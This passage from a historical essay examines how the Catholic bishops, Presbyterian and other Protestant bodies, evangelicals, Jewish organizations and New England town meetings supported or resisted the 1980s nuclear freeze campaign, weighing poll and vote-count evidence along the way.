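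The bishops also allowed Catholics to disagree about the halt, because it depended on how large the arsenals were, whether they were adequate, and whether each country could verify that the other had stopped. A Catholic senator who voted against the freeze was therefore disagreeing with his bishops without violating church teaching, whereas a Catholic officer who planned an attack on a city was violating it.

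In a note attached to the recommendation, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops explained that they had chosen their own language because they did not want "to be identified with one specific political initiative" or to have their words used against specific political measures. So the campaign could not claim them as members, and Reagan could not quote their caution as opposition to the freeze. Their wording was also slightly narrower than Forsberg's. They referred to new weapons systems, while she would have stopped production of all nuclear weapons, including existing designs.

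The bishops therefore endorsed most of the freeze policy on prudential grounds, but not the campaign for it. This is a qualified form of the first of the four levels of support. Some bishops went further as individuals. Archbishops John May of St. Louis and Rembert Weakland of Milwaukee advocated a freeze before the committee's text appeared.

The bishops' reserve did the campaign little harm, since Time, Christianity Today and Dissent all described them as calling for a freeze. It may even have helped, because a church that had held its own hearings and chosen its own wording was hard to dismiss as a front for activists, let alone for Moscow.

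### Objections and replies

The administration's main objection was about bargaining. State Department spokesman Alan Romberg argued that making a halt the priority would reduce the chances of deep cuts. Cort replied that this meant producing more nuclear weapons as the best way to get rid of them. His reply is unfair, because Romberg's argument has some force. A country can trade away a planned missile only while it is still free to build it. The bishops recommended both a halt and deep cuts, but they could not determine from just war theory which would work better as a first step. In public, Reagan avoided a fight and said he thought the bishops' purpose was the same as his.

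Hannan's complaint about communism had more effect on the text. The final letter includes a long passage on Soviet repression, in which the bishops denied that the American and Soviet systems were morally equivalent. They still said that both governments had an interest in never using nuclear weapons. Hannan, still dissatisfied, argued in the debate that the bishops' reasoning would have forbidden attacks on German cities in the Second World War and let the Nazis win, and he promised to preach against the letter.

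Other critics doubted that bishops should be judging weapons. Bishop Edward O'Rourke of Peoria thought the clergy were experts on moral principles but not always on applying them. Robert Spaeth, a lay dean at a Catholic college in Minnesota, told Ostling that he deferred to the pope on infallibility, "but if a bishop tells me the MX missile is bad, that's my field." Quentin Quade of Marquette University argued the case more carefully. He interpreted the Second Vatican Council as asking the clergy to preach principles and lay people to put them into practice.

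Bernardin replied that newspaper editors also write about subjects in which they have no technical training, after studying them and consulting experts. The distinction between principles and prudential judgments was a better reply, though it conceded part of Quade's point, since the bishops kept their right to recommend policies but gave up any claim that Catholics must accept them.

Some conservatives blamed the conference's Washington staff, especially Father J. Bryan Hehir, the committee's top adviser, for steering the bishops to the left. Bernardin found the suggestion demeaning. Others feared that so much politics would crowd out religion. Yet Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* says that, to the writer's knowledge, no other bishops' statement on a political issue explained Catholic social teaching so carefully.

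The sharpest criticism concerned evidence. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* questioned the claim that one nuclear explosion would lead to all-out war, on which the judgment against first use depends. To support this claim, the draft cited testimony before the committee, which readers could not check. In the final letter, the bishops referred readers to published statements by former officials and a retired general. Two of those officials, Brown and Smith, had also testified, so their statements probably reflect part of what the committee heard. The bishops also softened the draft's statement that commanders "would not be able" to exercise strict control by adding "probably."

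European bishops lived where a conventional war would be fought, and many worried that a ban on first use of nuclear weapons would make one more likely. On April 28, five days before the Chicago vote, the West German bishops declined to support no first use and backed NATO's policy of flexible response. The American bishops had partly accommodated them by allowing that Europe might need nuclear weapons "for a time." But the two hierarchies had applied the same moral tradition to the same weapons and reached different conclusions. That supports the Americans' claim that the question was prudential, and it gave doubtful Catholics a respectable reason to disagree with the American bishops.

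### What dioceses, parishes and schools did

The bishops asked every diocese and parish to make teaching the whole letter a high priority for several years. They suggested a prayer for peace at every Mass. They committed themselves to fasting and giving up meat on Fridays, and invited other Catholics to join them. They told priests that Catholics would know the letter "only as well as you know it, preach and teach it."

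Some dioceses responded energetically. Bishop Kenneth Untener of Saginaw, Michigan, distributed 18,000 copies of a draft to Catholics, Lutherans and other churches in his area before the final text was ready, and found that it brought people together. The Seattle archdiocese's Justice and Peace Center published *Dialogue for Peace with Justice* in 1984, which the Heritage Foundation's conservative critique, *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, cites. Among educators, Henriot and Spohn (1985), in *Jesuits and Peacemaking*, took up the bishops' request for help in forming consciences. Henriot's essay discusses the strains of peace work on priests, including fear and the wish to stay respectable.

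*Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (Wald 1992) gives a less encouraging national picture. It cites a church official's account that the bishops' conference merely passed on information and gave parishes no programs or guidelines for discussing the letter. A survey in the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, found that only 10 percent of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit. Many of the others could have read about it in a newspaper before their priest mentioned it, so the survey doesn't show how many priests discussed it.

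In a 1989 national survey, only 28 percent of Catholics said they had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, the lowest figure for any of six issues and almost the same as among Protestants. More than 70 percent reported guidance from the clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behavior. Interest in nuclear weapons had faded by then, but the bishops had asked for teaching that would continue for years.

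| Activity | Level of support | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a halt | Endorse, for the policy but not the campaign | 238 of 247 bishops voting |
| Hearings, drafts and the letter | Run its own program | National, over more than two years |
| Circulating and studying the text | Run its own program | Strong in some dioceses, weak in many parishes |
| Prayers at Mass and Friday fasting | Bring its members to act, through worship | Recommended to all Catholics |
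| Hunthausen's tax refusal and break-ins at weapons plants | None, because individuals acted on their own | A small minority |

The table omits the second level, lending resources, because the bishops' program for parishes contained nothing for the freeze campaign. Local priests decided whether freeze groups could use church halls. The program also did not include petitions or lobbying. The bishops asked for education, prayer and penance, which they regarded as within their proper work, and left each Catholic to decide what political action should follow.

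### Did Catholic opinion change?

There were reasons to expect the letter to have little effect. American Catholics widely ignored their church's ban on birth control, and before 1983 the most devout had tended to be the most nationalistic. Catholics were the country's largest denomination but made up only one percent of its conscientious objectors in the two world wars.

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, thought the letter had succeeded anyway. He used the General Social Survey, a national poll that asks a new sample of Americans each time whether the country spends too much, too little or the right amount on various things, including "the military, armaments and defense." In an April 1985 article, he reported that Catholic opposition to arms spending had increased 20 percent after the letter appeared.

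Wald went back to the same survey, compared Catholics with Protestants over several years, and found a "sharp but short-lived" Catholic reaction against military spending. Two other results support the idea that the letter caused it. Catholics with the strongest ties to the church responded most, which reversed the older pattern. Catholic opinion on spending outside defense hardly moved, so Catholics were not simply becoming more liberal overall. But in a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5 percent more likely than Protestants to think defense spending was too high, about the same gap as before the letter.

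Henry Kenski and William Lockwood concluded instead that Catholics and Protestants held much the same views. In 1984 the survey's directors had tested three versions of the question, each on a third of the sample. Kenski and Lockwood found a significant difference between the two groups only on the original wording, and not when interviewers asked about "national defense" or "strengthening national defense." Wald replied that the original question was more precise and therefore the better measure.

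His reply is reasonable but doesn't fully resolve the problem. The survey reached about 1,500 people a year, perhaps a quarter of them Catholic, so a third of the sample would have contained only about 125 Catholics, with a margin of error of around nine percentage points either way. A real shift could easily show up in one third of the sample and not in another, and chance could produce a gap where none existed. None of the three questions mentioned nuclear weapons. Catholics' views probably shifted somewhat in 1984, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

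Any change in opinion probably came more from press coverage than from the parishes. Fewer than a third of Catholics interviewed in 1987 said they were familiar with the letter. The public drafts, the White House's complaints and the televised debate had kept the bishops in the news for a year, but when the coverage ended, most parishes had no program to replace it.

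## Protestant, evangelical and Jewish networks

Few Protestant denominations give their leaders the authority that Catholic bishops have. Most set national policy by a vote of elected delegates, many of them lay people. This gave supporters of disarmament more places to start, since a motion in one congregation could eventually reach a national assembly. But the assembly had little power to make other congregations act on its decision.

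### The Presbyterian peacemaking program

Presbyterians adopt positions through a clear sequence of steps. Each congregation elects elders, who govern it with the pastor as a body called the session. Ministers and elders from an area's congregations form a presbytery, which can send a formal request, called an overture, to the national General Assembly. The assembly's delegates, called commissioners, vote on the overture, and national staff carry out the decision.

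In 1975, after the American defeat in Vietnam, the General Assembly of the United Presbyterian Church asked its advisory council on social questions to rethink the church's approach to peace and foreign policy. The council appointed a task force of 13, mostly pastors and professors, with a former Pentagon official among its consultants. The task force wrote the United Presbyterian Church's *Peacemaking: The Believers' Calling* (1980). Thirty-one presbyteries, including Detroit, Philadelphia and South Florida, sent formal proposals on peace to the 1980 assembly. The 625 commissioners met in Detroit that June and made peacemaking their church's priority for four years, according to Christianity Today's *United Presbyterian Church in the U.S.A. General Assembly*. They also voted against the MX missile and increases in the military budget.

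Forsberg's Call had appeared only two months earlier, and the Presbyterians had been preparing for five years. The freeze was not yet popular, so they can't have been following public enthusiasm for it. They were also not already a peace organization, so they are some of the better evidence that an ordinary institution could move before public opinion did. However, the task force deliberately recommended no position on particular policies, so the program committed the church to peacemaking in general and not to the freeze.

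The commissioners adopted the report's call to action and its recommendations but only "received" the background analysis, meaning they acknowledged it without making it policy. In that analysis, the task force criticized the SALT treaties for missing the main issue, disarmament. The Episcopal Church's 1982 convention only received an entire peace report, *To Make Peace* (Episcopal Church, 1985). A campaign that counted both churches as supporters would have obscured the fact that only the first had adopted its report's recommendations.

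The Presbyterian program had its own income. The commissioners asked every congregation to take a collection on World Communion Sunday each fall, keep 25 percent for its own peace work, pass 25 percent to the regional bodies and send the rest to the national program. The national share was to support a permanent full-time staff post. A congregation that raised $400, for example, would have $100 for speakers or films, which would give it a reason to form a committee to spend the money.

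In September William Thompson, the chief administrative officer of the United Presbyterian Church, wrote to every congregation. The church's printed edition includes his letter, which went out with the report, a discussion guide, a glossary and suggested Bible passages. Pastors could also order special offering envelopes for free. The Catholic bishops later asked their parishes for several years of teaching but gave them little help of this kind.

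The commissioners also encouraged presbyteries and sessions to share resources with community peace groups, and wanted more congregations to join the church's network for lobbying Congress. A local freeze group could therefore approach a Presbyterian church that already had permission, and perhaps some money, to work with it. But the commissioners "directed" only their national staff and "requested" action from congregations, which could decline.

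The Episcopal commission had argued against relying on special staff because it thought peace was too important to delegate and belonged in all the church's structures. The worry is reasonable, since others may leave the work to whoever is hired, but without staff no one is responsible for tasks such as mailing study guides. The Presbyterian program was still running thirty years later, although Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.)'s *On Strengthening the Peacemaking Program* (2010) notes that some of its designated funds had run down.

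Some members resented the attention to politics. When the United Presbyterians merged with the main southern Presbyterian church in 1983, Christianity Today's *For Presbyterians, the Civil War Finally Ends* (1983) complained that most of the assembly's time had gone to social and political issues on which evangelicals themselves might disagree.

### Other Protestant churches

Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let's Do It Again*, a 2026 essay by veterans of the movement, claims that nearly every American faith group endorsed the freeze campaign. This is too generous, since the Catholic bishops avoided naming the campaign and the largest evangelical federation took no position. What the churches adopted varied a good deal:

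| Body | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United Presbyterian Church | Made peacemaking a four-year priority and opposed the MX | 1980 |
| Episcopal Church | Received a peace report without adopting it | 1982 |
| Two Lutheran denominations | Urged the elimination of nuclear weapons | 1980s |
| American Baptist executive ministers | Called the weapons' existence "a direct affront to our Christian beliefs" | 1980s |
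| United Church of Christ | Declared itself a "just peace church" | 1985 |
| United Methodist bishops | Rejected nuclear deterrence in *In Defense of Creation* | 1986 |

The Methodist bishops went further than the Catholic bishops, who had accepted deterrence on strict conditions. Yet the Methodist document probably did little for the freeze campaign, whose support in Congress had already shrunk. A stronger statement is also not necessarily more useful to an organizer, because a church can call for the elimination of all nuclear weapons without committing its members to do anything about the next weapon in the budget.

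The National Council of Churches, to which most of these denominations belonged, also took a position on the freeze, and its politics drew hostile press coverage. Historic peace churches such as the Quakers, whose American Friends Service Committee had helped publish the Call, already supported the freeze.

A single congregation could also have national influence. In 1978 hundreds of Christians met at the Riverside Church in New York to discuss the arms race, and the Presbyterian task force credited them with prompting many local and regional conferences. Cora Weiss directed Riverside's disarmament program, which continued the discussion. Churches also provided meeting space. In his interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Kehler recalls that the first organizing meeting for a national freeze campaign took place in September 1980 in a church building across the street from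 the United Nations.

### Sojourners, Hatfield and Billy Graham

Evangelicals, who emphasize personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and spreading the faith, were harder to recruit. Many had supported Reagan in 1980. But a small evangelical network had helped start the freeze campaign.

Senator Hatfield's 1979 amendment gave Kehler the idea for his ballot question. Hatfield was an evangelical who had seen the ruins of Hiroshima as a young naval officer, according to WORLD's *Crossing divides*. The Christian Century's *The peaceable senator* says he sought out the editor Jim Wallis after reading the first issue of the *Post-American*, the magazine that became *Sojourners*. Wes Granberg-Michaelson, a former Hatfield aide, later became the magazine's managing editor.

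Accounts differ about who influenced whom. Kehler understood that Hatfield got the amendment largely from advisers, including members of the Sojourners community in Washington who went to prayer breakfasts with him. They had also joined discussions with Forsberg and others in the peace movement. Kehler was repeating what he had heard, however, and Sojourners describes only the later step, when Wallis told Kehler about Hatfield's proposal. The accounts are compatible, and both suggest that the idea circulated among a few people who already knew one another.

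The amendment never came to a vote, and it may have been narrower than Kehler remembered. He described a halt covering all nuclear weapons, but *SALT II Only Alternative to Annihilation*, a March 1981 Christianity Today editorial supporting Hatfield, described a freeze on strategic missile systems. The editors added that the average evangelical had chosen to stay silent on the question.

Hatfield had already lost evangelical friends over his politics. Religion Dispatches' *Mark O. Hatfield and the Politics of an Earlier Era* reports that Bill Bright, who headed the student ministry Campus Crusade for Christ, shut down an advisory board partly because of complaints about Hatfield, who sat on it.

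Billy Graham had a much larger following. The Presbyterian task force described him as once "a seemingly uncritical supporter" of American military policy. After visiting Auschwitz for the first time, he spoke against the arms race. Wallis recalls in Sojourners' *Hearts & Minds* that he wrote to ask Graham whether this was a change of heart, and Graham replied that it was. In an interview that followed in August 1979, Graham called nuclear weapons a moral and spiritual issue as well as a political one and said a holocaust was almost certain if the arms race continued. The Presbyterians quoted him at length the next year, so his statement in a small evangelical magazine reached the pastors of a mainline denomination.

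### The White House and the "evil empire" speech

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), a federation of about 38,000 churches, was publicly neutral on the freeze, but its Washington director, Robert Dugan, was privately working against it. Letters in the Reagan Library's *Evangelicals (1 of 7)* show that on December 3, 1982, he invited Reagan to address the NAE's next convention and suggested national defense as the subject. He told Morton Blackwell, the White House aide who dealt with religious conservatives, that evangelicals were still undecided and could become a major source of support. He also wrote that his office was "working behind the scenes" against a drift toward the freeze and was influencing leading evangelical journals.

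The administration already had allies among religious conservatives. Blackwell's files, in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (8 of 16)*, include a contact list with the Moral Majority and Christian Voice, two religious-right organizations. His office also cleared a representative of the National Christian Action Coalition to attend a briefing by Eugene Rostow, the head of the government's arms control agency, on July 30, 1982, six days before the House vote on the freeze. Most of the other guests came from military, veterans' and conservative groups.

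Dugan's suggestion did not shape the speech at first. In a memo of February 18, 1983, Blackwell and a colleague recommended that Reagan talk about school prayer, abortion and infanticide, and didn't mention nuclear weapons. Reagan's speech in Orlando on March 8 covered those subjects and nuclear weapons. Reagan (1983), in *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the National Association of Evangelicals*, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire," warned his audience about the freeze, and asked them to speak out against people who would leave the United States in "a position of military and moral inferiority."

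The audience interrupted Reagan with applause about 18 times, according to Christianity Today's *Reagan Courts Evangelical Clout against Nuclear Freeze*. Arthur Gay, the NAE's president, sat on the stage but did not applaud the remarks on the freeze. He estimated that at least a quarter of NAE members were pacifists or opposed all use of nuclear weapons, since the membership included Mennonites and Brethren. He thought the NAE had no right to silence them.

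The next day, two theologians disagreed in front of the convention. Ronald Sider argued that nuclear war was too destructive for just war theory to be any use, and that threatening to use the weapons was as immoral as using them. Harold O. J. Brown defended deterrence and warned that a freeze might turn out to be unilateral, which would dismantle America's defenses. Sider wanted the NAE to spend several years studying the question as carefully as the Catholic bishops had.

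Thomas Zimmerman, who led the Assemblies of God, the NAE's largest denomination, explained why this was unlikely. He said his church had not grown by taking up issues on which people could reasonably disagree, and that its members put evangelism first. Endorsing either side would have threatened that growth.

The NAE never officially sided with Reagan. In May it helped sponsor a conference on peacemaking in Pasadena, California, with *Sojourners* and Reagan's home congregation. Wallis and Dugan sat on the conference's executive committee. A letter in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (4 of 16)* shows that the organizers told the White House that, unlike the Catholic bishops, they planned no joint statement. About 1,400 people came. Dugan had told Blackwell that his office was trying to make sure the conference heard strong conservative voices. The advance program listed a retired Air Force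 general and a senator who favored a strong defense, but Brown and other prominent conservatives turned down invitations.

Southern Baptists, the country's largest Protestant denomination, belonged to neither the NAE nor the National Council of Churches. Their congregations govern themselves, so a vote at their annual convention would not have bound them. Freeze organizers would have had to recruit Southern Baptists mostly one congregation at a time.

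### What evangelicals told pollsters

In mid-May 1983, two months after Reagan's speech, Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults for the NAE. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* gives the results for an immediate, verifiable freeze by both countries:

| Group | Favor | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelicals | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Others | 75% | 16% | 9% |

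Most of the difference between evangelicals and other respondents comes from people without an opinion. Among those with one, 77 percent of evangelicals and about 82 percent of the others favored a freeze. Only 17 percent of the sample, about 260 people, counted as evangelicals, so the five-point gap could easily be chance. Reagan had evidently not persuaded most evangelicals to oppose the freeze, but without an earlier poll nobody can tell whether he changed some minds.

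Jim Bell, the consultant who analyzed the poll for the NAE, thought the support was largely hypothetical. He may not have been neutral. The Counter Freeze Committee's anti-freeze *Nuclear Freeze Lobby Scandal* (1983) lists among its collaborators James S. Bell Jr., a former director of the Gallup Religion Poll who is very probably the same man. But other answers support his interpretation. Some 76 percent of evangelicals doubted that the Soviets would allow inspections on their territory, and more than half thought American nuclear inferiority was the greater risk of war. Christianity Today's *A Study Finds No Connection between Christian Beliefs and Political Party Affiliation* reports a similar finding by Stuart Rothenberg, that evangelicals tended to favor both a freeze and higher defense spending.

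Such people were possible recruits for organizers, and they had few places to discuss the subject. A later NAE poll found that few evangelical churches offered any forum on war and peace, according to Christianity Today's *New Program Will Help Churches Study War and Peace*. The NAE responded with a study program that would not advocate policies.

### Jewish organizations

The Union of American Hebrew Congregations, the federation of Reform synagogues, was the most active Jewish body in the freeze campaign, according to Sojourners. Led by Rabbis Alexander Schindler and David Saperstein, it organized forums in synagogues and community groups around the country. Conservative and Orthodox organizations were less prominent.

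In 1983 the writer and activist Arthur Waskow founded the Shalom Center to develop a Jewish response to the arms race. He drew on the story of Noah, in which God promises never again to destroy the earth by flood, and warned that human beings could now destroy it by fire. The Holocaust strengthened this argument for many Jews, but it could also support the opposite conclusion, that people who trust an enemy's good intentions may not survive.

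Concern for Soviet Jews also gave Jewish organizations reasons both to oppose and to support a freeze. They had campaigned for years for the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate, and the number leaving had fallen from about 51,000 in 1979 to about 1,300 in 1983. A government that treated its Jewish citizens this way might not keep an arms agreement. But emigration had been highest when relations between Washington and Moscow were better, so an agreement might help more Jews leave.

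Israel presented a more practical problem because it relied on American military aid, and its supporters in the United States needed good relations with a White House that opposed the freeze. A general campaign against military spending could have been awkward for them. The freeze was easier to support because it covered only American and Soviet nuclear forces.

### Clergy and lay members

Critics of the mainline churches often said that national statements represented the views of only a few officials. *The Churches and the War*, a critical essay published in The National Interest around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, quotes the church historian Martin Marty's remark that a mainline position is "only six people in a room on Riverside Drive," where several denominations had offices. The essay reports that 72 percent of mainline clergy voted for Carter in 1980, while Reagan won 69 percent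 of Episcopalians, 67 percent of Presbyterians, 56 percent of Lutherans and 53 percent of Methodists.

Those figures reflect a real political gap, but they exaggerate disagreement about the freeze, because many Reagan voters supported it. If Presbyterians favored it at the 75 percent rate Gallup found among nonevangelicals, at least 42 percent of them would have both voted for Reagan and supported the freeze. Clergy and members may therefore have agreed about the freeze even though they disagreed about Reagan, who opposed it.

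Marty's joke also doesn't fit the Presbyterian decision very well, because 31 presbyteries had asked for action and 625 commissioners voted. Still, about half of the commissioners were ministers, and the rest were elders willing to give a week to church business. Their vote was good evidence of what active Presbyterians thought, but much weaker evidence of what a member who came to church twice a month thought, and no evidence of what that member heard there. In the 1989 survey that Wald cited, Protestants were about as unlikely as Catholics to remember their pastor speaking about nuclear disarmament. Receipts from the peacemaking collection would be a better guide, because each session had to decide whether to hold the collection and each member had to decide what to give.

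## Town meetings and ballot questions

Between 1980 and 1983, freeze supporters put their proposal to hundreds of New England town meetings and then to statewide votes. Any registered voter can attend a town meeting, speak and vote, with no bishops or delegates deciding for them, so when a town approved the freeze, nobody could say that its leaders had acted without their members' support. Opponents argued instead that a town had no business voting on nuclear weapons. The results also record how many people voted no, which few endorsements do.

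### How a question reaches a town

Voters in most Vermont and New Hampshire towns meet every March to elect officers and decide how to spend the town's money. A moderator takes them through a list of numbered articles, called a warning in Vermont and a warrant in New Hampshire. Arnie Alpert became an organizer for the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC) in New Hampshire in August 1981. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert* (1987), he names a new dump truck, the library roof and a police cruiser as typical subjects. People in his own town could argue about a playground for 45 minutes. National questions were rare and generally came last.

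Residents could add an article by petition. In New Hampshire, the petition needed the signatures of ten registered voters and had to reach the town clerk by the end of January. *Vermont's "town meeting revolt"* (Wallenberg, 2005) gives Vermont's requirement as five percent of a town's voters, though the rule may have been different in 1982.

The freeze article was an advisory resolution, which stated an opinion but bound nobody, unlike the local laws some communities passed against nuclear weapons. It carried weight partly because Vermonters had no other way to vote on the subject as a state. They cannot petition to put a question on the statewide ballot, but the town votes on the freeze had much the same effect as a statewide vote, according to the Initiative and Referendum Institute's *Vermont*. The Burlington Free Press' *Vermont Towns Strongly Endorse Uranium Bans* (1980) describes a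 similar effort in March 1980, when towns voted against uranium mining while the state Senate was considering a bill. Northern New England also had a conservative reputation, so politicians paid attention when its towns voted to stop an arms buildup.

### Western Massachusetts, November 1980

The freeze first went before voters on the day Reagan won the presidency. In three state senate districts, Question 7 asked whether the district's senator should vote for a resolution on nuclear weapons. The resolution would ask the president to propose a mutual moratorium to the Soviet Union and ask Congress to move the money saved to civilian use.

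Accounts differ about whose idea the ballot question was. Wittner writes that enthusiasts put it on the ballot too early for the movement's leaders, and that Kehler, Frances Crowe and others then worked to avoid a defeat. The participants remember it as their own plan. According to a staff member's account published by the AFSC, Crowe worked in its western Massachusetts office and joined Kehler, who had experience with referendums against nuclear power, to get the question on the ballot. Kehler told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that they gathered signatures in early 1980 and spent the following months on house meetings, rallies and television spots. He found that people opened up when a canvasser told them they would be voting on the question in November.

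The official returns appear in Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1980*:

| District | Yes | No | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire | 33,319 | 22,783 | 12,874 |
| Franklin and Hampshire | 41,190 | 22,665 | 7,885 |
| Hampden | 20,570 | 20,195 | 13,408 |
| Total | 95,079 | 65,643 | 34,167 |

The moratorium won 59 percent of the votes, not the two-to-one margin that Kehler remembered. It carried 57 of the 62 cities and towns, not the 59 that Wittner and many others give. In Berkshire, Becket and Otis voted no. Massachusetts Election Statistics returns show that the moratorium also lost by nine votes in Rowe, in the Franklin and Hampshire district, and by 36 in Wilbraham and 178 in Springfield, both in Hampden. With margins this small, an early count could easily have put two of the five on the winning side. In Springfield, the largest city in the three districts, 28 percent of voters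 left the question blank.

Supporters liked to point out that the region had voted for Reagan on the same day, which was true of many towns but not of the whole area. Polidata's *Election History for Massachusetts* shows that Carter won Berkshire County 43 to 40 percent. Carter and the independent John Anderson together received more votes there than the moratorium did, so the measure could have carried the county without any Reagan voters, although it probably had some.

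Another question on the same ballot is better evidence of the proposal's reach. In Franklin and Hampshire, a moratorium on nuclear power plants lost by 439 votes, while the weapons moratorium won by more than 18,000, according to the Massachusetts Election Statistics returns. Thousands of people who did not vote against nuclear power voted to halt nuclear weapons, so support for the proposal extended well beyond the area's antinuclear activists.

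Kehler spent election night telephoning news organizations until three in the morning, and they told him it wasn't a story. The Nation and a few peace and religious journals reported it.

### A walk from Washington to Moscow, Vermont

Peace workers in neighboring Vermont did notice. David McCauley had been on the AFSC's staff there since 1974, according to a guide to its records at the University of Vermont. The AFSC's New England staff had argued about whether to support the freeze, because it would not abolish any weapons. McCauley then brought a newsprint chart to a regional meeting and promised that 15 Vermont towns would approve the freeze in 1981 and 175 in 1982. By the AFSC's count, 17 Vermont towns approved it in March 1981. Alpert adds three in New Hampshire, where people had picked up the idea from friends across the border.

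McCauley's plan included a walk from Washington to Moscow, two small communities in Vermont. The AFSC account implies that the walk came before the 1981 meetings, but Alpert places it in August 1981, around the anniversaries of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His date is more convincing because he also describes New Hampshire walkers coming home and starting work on the 1982 meetings. The walk took about three days, and the marchers talked about the freeze along the way. The local event became national news when the federal government barred a Soviet embassy representative from speaking in Moscow, Vermont.

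### Ten signatures and a mailing list

Alpert found plenty of people in New Hampshire who cared about peace but no local groups that met regularly. He thought the freeze article could lead people to form some. The AFSC had a mailing list of about 1,500 people in the state, and its fall newsletter offered them information on the arms race, getting an article onto the warrant and starting a group. In Peterborough, people who had been on the Vermont walk contacted others in Hancock, Harrisville, Jaffrey and Rindge, and together they formed the Monadnock Peace Coalition.

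The mailing list averaged only about 20 names for each of the 70 or 80 towns that eventually took up the article, but ten signatures were enough. To collect them, petitioners had to explain the freeze to their neighbors, and they learned who agreed, who didn't, and who wanted to do more than sign. By the end of January a town had the beginnings of a group that could later write to Congress or take a bus to New York. Many of the recruits were active in churches or had fought the Seabrook nuclear plant, and in Carroll County most were over 60.

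A town rarely did more for the freeze than endorse it, and the new peace group did everything else. This was not quite bloc recruitment, because a town meeting adjourns and the town's officers go back to running the town, while a congregation meets again the next week. The meeting still gave the peace group a deadline and an audience that had not come to hear about peace.

### Vermont, March 1982

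On March 2, 1982, most of Vermont voted. The next morning Tedford (1982), in *129 Towns Back Freeze Of Weapons*, reported that 129 towns had approved the freeze and 18 had rejected it. Six had tabled the article, which killed it for the year. Some towns were nearly unanimous, in both directions:

| Town | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Colchester | 1,195 | 638 |
| Winooski | 586 | 304 |
| Pittsfield | 43 | 2 |
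| Lyndon | 110 | 118 |
| Danville | 73 | 152 |
| Franklin | 11 | 113 |

A count of towns gives Pittsfield's 45 voters the same weight as Colchester's 1,833. Some towns also held no vote. People in Barton decided against one, 56 to 32. Barre Town's elected governing board, the selectmen, refused to hold one, though an informal survey of voters entering the booths found about 800 for and 200 against.

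*How Vermont ended the Cold War, and other lessons in grassroots power*, in The Commons, gives a different statewide total from *Voters Still Interested in Peace, Disarmament*, which The Burlington Free Press published in 1983, a year after the vote.

| Source | Approved | Considered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedford | 129 | At least 160 | Incomplete |
| Wittner | 159 | 180 | 21 |
| The Commons | 160 | 192 | 32 |
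| AFSC | 177 | Not given | n/a |
| The Burlington Free Press | 178 | 195 | 17 |

Tedford's figure is low because he was writing before all the towns had reported. Wittner and The Commons nearly agree on the number of approvals, and their totals would be consistent if Wittner counted towns that voted and The Commons counted towns with the article on the warning. The 12 extra towns would then be places like Goshen, which tabled the article, and Barton.

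The two higher figures are harder to accept. If 178 of 195 towns approved, only 17 did not, but Tedford had already found 18 rejections on the first night, not counting the towns that tabled the article. Somebody may have added two years together, since 160 approvals in 1982 and the AFSC's 17 from 1981 make 177. That is a guess, and a fuller count of the 1982 vote could also have produced the higher numbers. About 160 is the safer figure. On any of the full counts, between 83 and 91 percent of towns approved, so the disagreement doesn't affect the main result.

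Two weeks earlier, reporters had asked Alpert why anyone in Washington or Moscow would care what voters in Rindge thought. Within days of the Vermont vote, the networks and opinion pages were discussing it. The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution reached the Senate the following week, as the New Hampshire meetings began. An early count found 27 New Hampshire communities in favor. By the AFSC's count, 330 town meetings across New England approved the freeze that year.

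### Is the arms race a town's business?

Voters in Conway, New Hampshire, reached Article 37, on the nuclear freeze, late on a Tuesday night and rejected it 131 to 112. In the 20-minute debate, according to Mt. Ear Chronicles' *Conway Town Meeting* (1982), people argued about Soviet conduct in Poland and Afghanistan and whether the question belonged on a town warrant. People applauded Joe Sullivan when he asked how many towns in Russia would be voting on it, and they also applauded Bill Marvel when he answered that Americans had all the more reason to speak if people there could not.

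Marvel defended the right to vote on the question, but Sullivan had also raised the practical objection that town meetings could put pressure on Washington when nothing like them could do so in Moscow. Supporters could only point to the proposal's bilateral wording.

In March 1983, when the town meeting in Benson, Vermont, reached the freeze article, a retired Army colonel, John Michael, objected that it was "irrelevant to the purpose of this meeting," which was to run the town. Voters upheld his objection by the required two-thirds majority, and the article died without a vote on the freeze itself. The decision was procedural and applied only to that meeting, and other towns voted on the freeze the same day. It does show that some New Englanders thought the question did not belong at town meeting, whatever they thought of the freeze.

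Supporters had two good answers. The resolutions only asked elected representatives to press the president, so the towns were not claiming any power over foreign policy. The federal government had also given these towns a role in its plans for nuclear war. Under its Crisis Relocation Plan, Vermont communities would take in people evacuated from southern New England. All twenty towns that had reported votes on the plan by the morning after the Benson meeting had rejected it. A town that might have to house and feed evacuees clearly has an interest in whether there is a war, but that interest better justifies voting on evacuation plans than judging how two governments should limit missile production.

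Whether voters knew enough to judge a freeze is a more serious problem than whether towns had jurisdiction. The Catholic bishops' committee held 14 hearings before the bishops recommended a halt, while Conway had 20 minutes. Alpert conceded that most people at a New Hampshire meeting were not well informed about the subject. A vote there was good evidence that people wanted the arms race to stop, but weak evidence that a freeze was the best way to stop it.

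Vermonters kept using their meetings this way. In 2005 some towns took up the Iraq War under the slogan "The War in Iraq is a Local Issue." The Nation's *Vermont Votes No to War* connects the slogan partly to the use of the state's National Guard. Wallenberg counted 49 cities and towns against the war. In 2012, 63 of 65 towns called for a constitutional amendment to overturn the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision on corporate political spending, according to The Commons.

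### The statewide votes of 1982

In the fall of 1982, much larger electorates voted on the freeze. Austin Ranney of the conservative American Enterprise Institute compiled the results for the magazine *Public Opinion*. A copy circulated in the White House and survives in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*. His totals leave out late absentee ballots. Turnout here means the share of the voting-age population that voted on the question.

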